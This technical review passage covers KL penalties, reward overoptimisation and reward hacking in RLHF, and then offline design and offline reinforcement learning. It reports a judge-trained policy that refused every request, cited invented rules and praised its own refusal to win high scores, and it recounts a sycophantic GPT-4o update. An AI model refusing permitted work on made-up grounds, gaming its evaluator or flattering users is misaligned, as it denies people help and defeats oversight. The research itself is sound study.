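Recent work with human ratings covers only the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, consider the exponential tilting that a KL penalty produces. They prove that, for small divergences, the change in human-rated quality is approximately

A√KL + B × KL

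This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n, but here the constants are derived. A is √2 times the covariance between the surrogate and human scores, divided by the standard deviation of the surrogate score. B measures how the gain starts to bend, and depends on how quality varies at extreme surrogate scores.

They tested the formula on summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, then predicted how the average rating of the rest would change if they gave more weight to high-scoring items. These predictions were more accurate than those from A alone. In a separate DPO experiment scored by a reward model, the gain was about half what ideal tilting would give at the same KL.

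The tests of the formula stopped at a KL of 0.1 nats, and Choi and colleagues warn that a negative B does not predict an eventual fall. The four-response example, where A is 0.85 and B is −0.28, shows why. At a divergence of 0.03 nats, the formula predicts a gain of 0.15 and the actual gain is 0.14. At 0.91 nats, it predicts a gain of 0.56, but the true value has fallen by 0.39. The formula does not predict this fall because a response as rare as D barely affects the start of the curve.

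For larger divergences, most studies use a model as the judge, and a model can give high scores to bad answers. In the 2026 study of judges, policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to avoid overoptimisation, and their gold scores kept rising. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one such policy. In every one, the policy refused the request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. The gold model gave these answers high scores, even when its instructions warned about the trick. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

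A rising gold score therefore does not prove that true performance is rising. A falling gold score is more informative, because the score would not fall if the policy were successfully exploiting the gold model's errors. Anthropic's version of the experiment, which Lambert describes, has a related weakness. Anthropic split its human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train the policy. The second model can reveal errors that come from the particular examples in the first half, but it probably shares any errors that come from the labellers.

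People can also miss a decline in true performance. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised or agreed with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts that the update looked good on offline tests and users in trials preferred it, but expert testers thought it felt wrong.

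Accuracy on a fixed test set does not show how far a judge can be trusted during optimisation. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced policies with lower peaks. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges led to much higher gold scores, but those judges had first learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, their reasoning judges also led to reward hacking.

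A failure can also become more common before average true performance starts to fall. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests learned visual rewards for robots against outcomes measured in a simulator, treats the growth of a particular failure and a decline in the gold score as two regimes of one continuum. In the four-response example, a penalty weight of 2 raises the average true value but also makes D, the worst response, about 15 times as common.

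## How strong should the penalty be, and what does caution cost?

So far the four-response example has made caution look cheap, because the rare response D scores 6 but is really worth −5. Suppose instead that D deserves its score, so the surrogate is right about everything. The same KL penalties then give very different results:

| β | True value if D is worth −5 | True value if D is worth 6 | Average of the two |
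|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.84 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | −4.68 | 5.79 | 0.56 |

Choosing β = 2 over β = 0.5 gains about 5 points if D is terrible and loses about 5 if D is excellent. For a given β, the policy is the same in both cases because the formula for π* uses only D's score and its reference probability. Neither shows whether the score is a mistake, so the penalty doesn't distinguish a rare excellent output from a rare error.

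If both cases are equally likely, the best β is close to 1 and the expected true value is 0.97, which is still poor. Someone who knew the odds could change D's score from 6 to 0.5, its average true value across the two cases, and drop the penalty. The policy would then always return C, which is worth 2.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a benefit and a drawback of a penalty on the same task. The study trained two Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). It rewarded them for correct answers, as judged by either a program or a small language model, and for formatting. The KL penalty had β = 0.05, which was not tuned for this task. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

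| | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |

The larger model collapsed with the judge when there was no penalty, but improved when there was one. With the program, the same penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely lowered the larger model's.

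The penalty probably caused the loss of 8 points by slowing training, which left the policy further from its optimum when the run ended. The formula for π* doesn't explain the loss, because a penalty this weak hardly limits the best achievable accuracy.

Loosening a penalty can also hurt performance without ever improving it. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene until it reached a target viewpoint. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with β = 0.05 and 9.4% with the weaker penalty of β = 0.01. Both penalties were too weak to stop reinforcement learning from making the model worse.

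### Two rules from the guarantees

The correlation guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues can serve as an objective. If r is the correlation between the surrogate and the true objective under the reference, maximising the guarantee means maximising

surrogate gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

with the gain measured in standard deviations of the surrogate score. The penalty strength is therefore √(1 − r²), which is 0.95 for r = 0.3, 0.6 for r = 0.8 and 0.14 for r = 0.99. Even a very good surrogate calls for some caution.

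In the four-response example with D worth −5, r is 0.87. The rule then picks almost exactly the best policy that a chi-squared penalty can produce, with a true value of 1.66. The rule works well here because the truth in this example is nearly the worst that the correlation allows.

This rule also fails if the test set misses D, and a test set of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of missing it. The measured correlation would then be 1, so the rule would set the penalty to zero and the policy would always return D.

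A second rule is to lower β as the amount of data grows. The chi-squared guarantees of Huang and colleagues are strongest at β = ε/√C, where C is the coverage of a good policy and ε is the surrogate's typical error. With n labels, ε shrinks like 1/√n, so quadrupling the labels should halve β.

The KL penalty has a similar rule if the errors have Gaussian-like tails of scale σ on both sides. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then limits the penalised policy's shortfall against a comparison policy at divergence K to at most βK + σ²/(2β), plus a term that does not depend on β. Setting β = σ/√(2K) minimises this bound, and this β again shrinks like 1/√n if σ does.

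Engineers can use either version to adjust a β that already works, but not to choose a starting value, because nobody knows C or the best K in advance. Both versions also rely on more labels reducing the error. More labels don't reduce mistakes that labellers make consistently, and lowering β would only expose the policy to those mistakes.

### How much divergence can the data support?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a different rule for the divergence budget K. In their model, every possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, which stands for how far comparisons made for one prompt help with others. The data are M comparisons between pairs chosen without any knowledge of the values. The expected gain over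 the reference is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K is the ceiling that Mroueh proved. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected value is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and the best of N such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

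To show that this ceiling is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking. The policy then takes a random subset of about e^K relevant responses and returns the highest-ranked one. This uses at most K nats. When K and the amount of data are both large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Random errors by labellers don't change the form of the result.

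Gains grow very slowly with data under this rule. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ and the divergence needed to reach it from 7.1 to 13.3 nats. With p = 0.01, the divergence needed would be 2.6 and 8.7 nats. Nobody measures p, so the formula does not determine the divergence budget. But once pM is large, each doubling of the data adds about 0.7 nats to it, whatever p is.

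The earlier rule, β proportional to 1/√n, allows far more divergence. If surrogate scores are normal under the reference, the optimum's divergence is proportional to 1/β², so doubling the data would double K. The rules differ because the 1/√n rule assumes that every label makes the surrogate more accurate across all of the reference's outputs, while the model behind the logarithmic rule assumes that a label provides information only about the responses being compared. Real reward models are somewhere between the two.

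The theory also explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. The surrogate in the proof gives each response its expected true value given the data. A response that appears in no comparison gets an average score, so this surrogate would never give an unfamiliar response like D a 6 by mistake. With this surrogate, a policy's expected score equals its expected true value, and the extra divergence allowed by too large a budget neither helps nor harms. Engineers need to stop near log M only because real reward models extrapolate badly, which the theory does not model.

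The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained surrogates with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The largest data set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. For each surrogate, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and fitted curves to these peaks. They repeated this with exponential tilting instead of best-of-n.

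A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the labels always agreed with the gold model, and 95% to 96% when random errors changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest surrogate with best-of-n and no label errors, a straight line explained 99.2% of the variation using √log M, 99.0% using log M, 80.3% using √M and 57.1% using M.

These fits are good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weak evidence for the square root. For the smallest surrogate, log M fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels had errors. The square root had a statistically clear advantage only for the two larger surrogates with error-free labels. The data sets also grew by adding prompts (the smallest had 600 comparisons on just two prompts), so the curve partly measures the value of varied prompts. Finally, the fits concern the height of the peak and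 do not test whether the best K grows like log M, which an engineer would need to know.

### Controllers and target success rates

In practice, engineers either fix β after trying a few values or let a program adjust it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the formula for the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used:

error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

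Because the error was limited, β could change by at most 2% per update. Correcting a starting value that is ten times too small therefore takes about 116 updates, during which the policy can overshoot its target. According to Lambert, the widely used library TRL has since deleted its version of this controller, and recent recipes use a small fixed β or none.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a target success rate can replace β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, inverts the formula for π* to find the β that gives a chosen success rate. To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs β = 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45. Because the same β gives different success rates for different models, Dymetman argues for fixing the target instead.

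The same β also has different effects on different prompts. Setting β to 0.455 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9. A success rate of 50% then rises to 90%, but 10% rises only to 50%, and 1% only to 8%. A fixed penalty thus holds the policy back most on the problems where its initial success rate is lowest.

The formulas also give the minimum divergence needed to return only correct answers. Keeping those answers in their original proportions achieves this minimum, which is −log(starting success rate) nats, or 2.3 for a rate of 10% and 4.6 for a rate of 1%. If training produces a much larger divergence, the excess comes from changes that correctness did not require.

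### Letting the reference move

A fixed reference becomes more restrictive as the policy improves, because good changes keep adding to the penalty. Periodically resetting the reference to the current policy relaxes this restriction, and in theory i rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/i. With β = 2 in the four-response example, one round raises the true value to 0.67. Two rounds give the β = 1 policy, worth 0.10, and four give the β = 0.5 policy, worth −4.68. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeating such updates indefinitely converges to pure reward maximisation. The number of resets therefore controls caution, as β does.

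*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler version that penalises divergence from both the original policy and the current one, giving the original a share α of the total penalty. This is the same as using one reference that blends the two policies. On a helpfulness task, a larger model preferred answers from PPO with both penalties to those from standard PPO about 60% of the time.

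Unlike endless resets, this method still limits the final policy. If training converges, the current and next policies are the same, and the formula reduces to π* with a penalty of α × β towards the original policy. With α = 0.5, the double penalty becomes an ordinary penalty of half the strength. Some of the gain over PPO may therefore come from a weaker penalty, although He and colleagues also report higher reward at a given KL.

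The gradient-regularisation study reports much larger gains from resets. It compared resets every 200 steps with a fixed KL penalty on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to judge the results against reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. They raised it from 54.1% to 70.2% for one Qwen2.5 model but lowered it from 82.5% to 82.0% for another. The study tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.1 for the fixed penalty and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

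The theory of resets does not predict this gain. The study attributes it to the long training between resets, which lets the policy settle where small changes to its weights hardly affect the score. The way the penalty was implemented may also have contributed. The study used TRL's standard KL estimate in the loss, which for GRPO is normally k3. Tang and Munos showed that using k3 in the loss penalises KL in the opposite direction. The optimum then has a different form, and i rounds at β are no longer equivalent to one round at β/i.

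### Gradient regularisation

If settling in flat regions helps, training can aim for them directly. *Gradient regularisation* subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective. At a sharp peak of the surrogate score, a tiny change in the weights causes a large drop in the score, so the gradient is large nearly everywhere around the peak, and the extra term steers training towards broader peaks.

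The argument for this is that true quality should change gradually between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the surrogate is probably an error. The study proves a version of this for policies that add normally distributed noise when choosing a point in a continuous space. Language models choose discrete tokens, so the evidence for them is experimental.

It trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1-nano both to label the preference data and to judge the final models. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers.

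| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All the runs stopped early, based on win rates during training, so the KL penalty did more than prevent a late decline. This is some evidence against Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping. Gradient regularisation did best at every model size. It beat the KL penalty again in two repetitions with the 1.5B model, although resets beat both methods in one of them. In the mathematics experiment at the start of this section, gradient regularisation scored higher than the KL penalty in all four comparisons, including 67.8% against 55.5% for the larger model with the judge.

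The method needs a second gradient computation for every update. In one mathematics run, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds. A more serious problem is that the surrogate's errors can also be broad. If labellers overrate every authoritative-sounding answer, the surrogate has a wide, flat region of scores that are all too high. According to the study, the method could favour such regions, though this was not observed.

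### The values people use

Published penalty strengths have fallen since 2019, and many recent recipes have no penalty. The table includes the research runs in two November 2026 papers, *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* and *Mind the Domain Gap*. The entries for open-instruct, OLMo, GLM, Kimi and TMax come from Lambert.

| Run or recipe | β |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries (2019) | 0.1 |
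| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries (2019) | 0.03 |
| open-instruct, a training library | 0.05 |
| *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, mathematics and code | 0.04 |
| *Mind the Domain Gap* | 0.01 |
| OLMo-2-7B, a run with automatically checked answers | 0 |
| Qu and colleagues, reasoning tasks (2026) | 0 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | no penalty |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | no penalty |
| TMax, an agent that uses a computer terminal (2026) | 0 |

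These numbers are on different scales. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group of answers, but does not divide the penalty. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so β = 0.04 acts like 0.02 on the original reward scale of 0 to 1. If only one is correct, it acts like about 0.013. If all eight are correct, only the penalty affects the update, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

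*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that the same recipe gives different results in different training libraries because they average the loss over tokens differently. It recommends recording the KL estimator, its placement and the averaging method along with β.

### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

When a program checks answers against a key, the reward has few errors for a penalty to guard against, but the penalty still slows learning. *iGRPO* (2026) tried several small values of β for mathematical reasoning, found only marginal gains, and recommended setting β to zero for simplicity. Without the penalty, the software also doesn't need to run a second copy of the model to compute reference probabilities.

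Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. The TMax team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe had none. They saw no instability below five turns of interaction, but it grew beyond ten. In such long tasks, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and the policy may change before an episode ends. Several developers therefore now restrict drift from the policy that generated the data. This limits step size but does not replace protection against a faulty reward.

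A KL penalty can still be useful with automatic checks. If a check accepts some wrong answers, as in Moya and colleagues' digit task, the penalty can keep those answers rare, provided they were rare to begin with.

### Which correct answers survive

Dymetman gives a reason to keep a penalty even when the check is perfect. Without one, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same reward, whether it produces a thousand different solutions or repeats one, so accidents of training determine which solutions remain. With a penalty, as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches a single policy, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed. For example, if the model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and is otherwise wrong, this policy gives them with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

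Lost variety has a practical drawback. Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it when given many attempts, sometimes below the original model's rate.

However, a small β protects variety only if the network can represent the ideal policy. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens, which count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reliably copy the first. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that each repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them, although nine sequences are correct. The reward for being correct more often outweighs the penalty, and the easiest way to be correct is to repeat one memorised answer.

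Dymetman points out that the same limited network can stay much closer to the ideal policy, for example by minimising forward KL from that policy. But that version is correct only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the original model. In this toy problem, the network can't be both highly accurate and varied. A large language model is far less restricted, so the example demonstrates a mechanism but not how strong it is in practice.

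### Other skills

Staying close to the original model may also preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. *RL's Razor*, a study by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert describes, measured how much models forgot after learning a new task. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised models that performed equally well on the new task, because reinforcement learning tended to find solutions closer to the original model.

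This supports keeping the divergence small, but not necessarily adding a penalty. Reinforcement learning had its advantage because it trained the model on its own outputs, which keeps it fairly close to the original model even when β is zero. The study measured forward KL, which is a natural measure of forgetting, whereas the usual penalty limits reverse KL.

### Repairing the surrogate instead

In the opening example, changing D's score to its expected value did better than any β. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) similarly argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that keeping the policy near a reference suppresses useful improvement and avoids the question of what the objective should be.

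If the absolute errors in the scores for each prompt add up to at most δ, maximising the worst-case true value means maximising the policy's expected score minus δ times its largest probability. This penalty spreads the policy out regardless of which responses score highly. Wang and colleagues instead minimise *regret*, the gap in value between the policy and the best policy under the same possible true scores. In training, this becomes a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy still rarely produces.

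The experiment trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The best gold score during training was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. Two versions that used an ensemble of separately trained reward models reached 0.94 and 1.00. The comparison had no run with an explicit KL penalty, so it doesn't show that repairing the surrogate beats restricting the policy. Most of the repairs scored below plain PPO.

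The basic regret method can't single out D as a likely error, because it treats errors on common and rare responses as equally plausible. In the four-response example, its ideal solution returns D 73% of the time when δ = 11, the exact size of D's error. In the practical version, δ grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy, so distance from the reference still determines how large a surrogate error the method allows for.

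Ensembles can sometimes identify doubtful scores. If several reward models disagree about D, subtracting their disagreement lowers D's score. If they all learned from data without D and extrapolate in the same way, they will agree on 6 and the correction will have no effect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested such an ensemble of three reward models on Reddit summaries and got a win rate of about 6%, even after enlarging each model from 410 million parameters to 1 billion. Its own method, which reduces the effect of updates where the reward model looks unreliable, reached 60%. In both papers the ensemble was a baseline for a new method, so better tuning might have improved it.

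Fresh labels address the problem more directly, because an optimised policy produces the responses that the surrogate overrates. In the four-response example, if we label 100 comparisons between outputs of the reference, there is about a one-in-five chance that any of them includes D. If the outputs come from the KL-penalised policy with β = 1, about 29 of the 100 comparisons include it. At β = 3 only about one does, so a strong penalty also makes errors take longer to find. Once the labels have corrected D's score, a policy optimised without a penalty can return C every time.

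Correcting the surrogate is expensive because people have to label new outputs repeatedly as the policy changes. A penalty can limit the damage from the surrogate's errors between rounds of labelling, and it can be weaker after each round that corrects them.

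## How does the trade-off look in design problems and offline reinforcement learning?

*Offline design* fits a predictor, the surrogate, to a fixed set of measurements, then searches for a new material, molecule or machine part with better predicted performance than all the known ones. For example, a laboratory may know the critical temperatures of 21,000 superconducting materials and have no money to make more.

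Caution tends to reduce performance more here than in language-model training. A language model's reference policy often gives good answers already, and optimisation makes them more common. In design, the aim is to beat everything in the data. One task in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) is to design a DNA sequence that binds strongly to a protein. The benchmark hides part of the data set, and the best sequence left for training scores 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the best sequence in the full set, so a method that only imitates its training data can't do well.

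*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) divides most earlier methods into those that restrict the search and those that change the predictor.

### Keeping the search close to known designs

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, restrict the search. They first fit a generative model to the designs that the predictor learned from, and this model, p₀, acts as the reference. Their predictor returns a distribution of possible values for each design x, which gives the probability P(S | x) that the design meets a goal S, such as exceeding a threshold. The method, known as CbAS, aims to sample from

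p(x | S) ∝ p₀(x) × P(S | x)

This is the KL-penalised optimum with log P(S | x) as the score and β = 1. The amount of caution therefore depends on the threshold and the predictor's uncertainty.

Few designs from p₀ meet an ambitious threshold, so the method raises the threshold gradually. In each round, it draws designs from the current generator and sets a threshold that a fair share can reach. It then refits the generator to these designs, weighting each by its chance of success and by the ratio of its probability under p₀ to its probability under the current generator. This ratio keeps the original data as the reference however many rounds there are.

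In the four-response example, conditioning on a score of at least 2 returns C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, as the 0.1-quantilizer does. Conditioning on the highest score, 6, always returns D if the predictor assigns no uncertainty to its scores. If it gives every score a standard deviation of 3, D's share falls to 1.3% and the average true value is 0.80. The method's safety therefore depends on the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates, which are hardest to get right far from the data.

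Newer generators use similar formulas. A diffusion model produces a design by removing noise in small steps, and *classifier guidance* adds a multiple ω of the predictor's gradient to each step. A larger ω gives the predictor more influence relative to the reference, so ω plays roughly the role of 1/β. In their review *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) say that designers use classifier guidance less than models trained directly on designs and their scores, probably because it needs an extra predictor that the search can exploit. They also describe a way to train sequence and diffusion generators to sample in proportion to p₀(x) × R(x), where R is a positive reward. This distribution is again the KL-penalised optimum, with log R as the score.

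All these methods need a good model of the known designs. In the Hopper benchmark, each design is a neural network that controls a hopping robot. Each network is described by 5,126 numbers, and the dataset has only 3,200 examples. The best of 128 controllers from CbAS scored 0.14, while the best one in the data scored 1.

### Lowering the predictions instead

Trabucco and colleagues' *conservative objective models* (COMs) need no generator. Each training step starts from known designs and follows the current predictor's gradient uphill for 50 steps, changing the designs so that their predicted values rise. The resulting designs are likely to be overrated. Training then minimises

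½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (mean prediction on climbed designs − mean prediction on the data)

The first term fits the predictor to the measurements. The second lowers predictions for designs reached by climbing and raises them for known designs, so that predictions don't fall everywhere. As the predictor changes, new climbs lead to other overrated designs, and training lowers the predictions for those too. After training, the answer is the design reached by a final climb of 50 steps from the best known design.

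Like β, α depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues rescale the measurements to a standard deviation of 1. They also adjust α during training to keep the difference in the second term below a cap of 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. In their tests, higher caps made the search more stable, which doesn't follow from the formula, since a higher cap should mean less caution.

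This method is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. Suppose the predictor could set each design's prediction independently. Minimising the loss would then give

prediction = measured value − α × (ρ − 1)

where ρ is the design's frequency among the climbed designs divided by its frequency in the data. With α = 0.1, a design that is 11 times as common among the climbed designs loses one point. If the climbs keep shifting towards the highest predictions, they settle when all the designs they still reach have equal predictions. That condition gives exactly the optimum of the chi-squared penalty with strength α. In this simple case, lowering the predictions and penalising the search are equivalent.

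In a neural network, lowering the prediction for one design also lowers the predictions for similar designs. Under smoothness assumptions, Trabucco and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the average prediction for climbed designs at or below their average true value. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues object that the climbs explore only a small part of the space outside the data. COMs partly avoids this problem by making the final search no longer than the training climbs, so it restricts the search as well as the predictor.

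### How well did conservative models work?

Each method in the benchmark proposes 128 designs. The table shows the true score of the median design, averaged over eight runs, for COMs and for gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor.

| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
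| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA, 50 letters | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

COMs did worse than plain gradient ascent on superconductors and the short DNA sequences, but far better on the three robot tasks. On two of those, Ant and Hopper, its median design was still clearly worse than the best known design. Gradient ascent also overoptimised, reaching good designs early and losing them later, while COMs stayed close to its best.

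The main result usually reported is the score of the best of the 128 designs. By this measure, COMs averaged 0.985 over seven tasks and gradient ascent averaged 0.750. About three-fifths of that lead came from Hopper, a task that later researchers have left out because its evaluations are unreliable. Gradient ascent scored 0.852 when it used the average of several predictors and 0.829 when it used the lowest of their predictions. Much of the benefit of an ensemble therefore seems to come from averaging out noise rather than from pessimism.

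Newer methods now outperform COMs. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 methods, including its own, SPADE. One of the tasks is to choose the proportions of five text sources for training a language model. The table shows the best of 128 designs.

| | Superconductor | Ant | D'Kitty | Text mixture | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters | Mean rank |
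|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the data | 0.399 | 0.565 | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.439 | 0.511 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.505 | 0.293 | 0.860 | 0.998 | 0.923 | 0.732 | 14.0 |
| CbAS | 0.503 | 0.846 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.903 | 0.652 | 16.2 |
| COMs | 0.481 | 0.878 | 0.929 | 0.815 | 0.937 | 0.755 | 15.3 |
| SPADE | 0.546 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 1.019 | 0.923 | 0.915 | 2.8 |

COMs beats gradient ascent on four of the six tasks but has a slightly worse mean rank, largely because of its score of 0.815 on the text mixture. COMs starts its search from the best known designs, so this score means the search made them worse.

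SPADE's predictor is a diffusion model that gives a distribution of possible values for each design, and its search maximises the mean of this distribution minus one standard deviation. An additional training term discourages the mean from exceeding the average value of the nearest known designs by more than a margin, and sets a minimum standard deviation. Both the margin and the minimum grow with distance from the data, so the limit on the mean is looser further out.

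Removing this term lowered SPADE's score on every task, but only by 0.008 to 0.040. Even without any of its additional training terms, SPADE beat COMs on five tasks. The distance penalty therefore explains only a small part of SPADE's lead. A better predictor and a search that allows for uncertainty probably matter more.

These rankings also depend on imperfect benchmarks. Kim and colleagues point out that the short DNA tasks are so restricted that simple gradient ascent does very well, and that a learned model scores the superconductors. A method could get a high superconductor score by exploiting that model's errors, just as a language model can exploit a gold reward model.

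### How value errors spread in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the surrogate is usually an *action value*, Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward that will follow action a in situation s, with later rewards counting slightly less. Training moves each estimate towards

observed reward + γ × Q(next situation, the policy's next action)

where γ is just below 1. The log supplies the reward and the next situation, but the policy chooses the next action, which may not be in the log. If Q overrates that action, the estimate for the action before it rises too, and the policy learns to seek out situations where the overrated action is available.

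With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 still adds about 6 to values 50 steps earlier. If each estimate along a long chain also adds its own overestimate of 0.1, the total error approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. An agent that learns only from a log can't try the overrated action and discover its mistake.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a framework called BRAC, which penalises divergence from the policy that produced the log. The penalty can apply only when the policy chooses an action, or it can also enter the value estimates:

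observed reward + γ × [Q(next situation, next action) − α × divergence in the next situation]

The second version penalises an action for the divergence it leads to later, as does the full gradient that Tang and Munos derived for tokens. According to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), none of three distance measures, including KL, had a consistent advantage in BRAC's experiments.

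Where the penalty was applied mattered more in a harder setting. BRAC's experiments had slightly favoured including it in the value estimates. *FOCAL* (2020) repeated the comparison for agents that must handle many related tasks. On complex tasks such as a simulated four-legged robot, including the penalty in the value estimates usually required an extremely strong penalty before training would converge, and the action values became hugely negative. When the penalty applied only to the choice of action, the values stayed realistic. Penalties in the value estimates accumulate over time as errors do, so a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 100 when γ = 0.99.

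A simpler method, TD3+BC, penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. If the two actions are treated as the centres of bell curves with the same fixed width, this distance is proportional to the KL divergence between the curves. Because the width is fixed, the penalty can't become enormous in unfamiliar situations the way it did with the overconfident references that Rudner and colleagues studied.

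*BRAC+* (2021) proves that value estimates can grow without limit even when the policy is penalised for departing from the logged data. The paper adds a term that limits the gradient of the value estimates, and reports scores 40% to 87% higher than those of earlier behaviour-regularised methods.

*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, was the model for COMs. It directly lowers the values of actions the policy tends to choose and raises those of actions in the log. If each value can change independently, the COMs calculation applies again, so an action's value falls by α × (ρ − 1), where ρ is its density ratio relative to the log. For an action 100 times as likely under the policy as in the log, the reduction is 99α, compared with 4.6α under BRAC's KL penalty. Conservative Q-learning also needs only the logged actions, while a KL penalty needs a model of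 the policy that produced them.

How much performance either kind of caution sacrifices depends on who produced the log. Staying close to the logged choices gives good driving if they came from a skilled driver, but not if the steering was random.

### When does more caution help?

In *ROOT*, Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested how data quality affects design methods by training them on only the worst designs in a data set. The table shows the best of 128 designs on two tasks.

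| Training data | DNA, gradient ascent | DNA, COMs | Ant, gradient ascent | Ant, COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.293 | 0.882 |
| Worst 50% | 0.580 | 0.935 | 0.394 | 0.898 |
| Worst 20% | 0.480 | 0.872 | 0.663 | 0.880 |
| Worst 10% | 0.559 | 0.771 | 0.619 | 0.845 |

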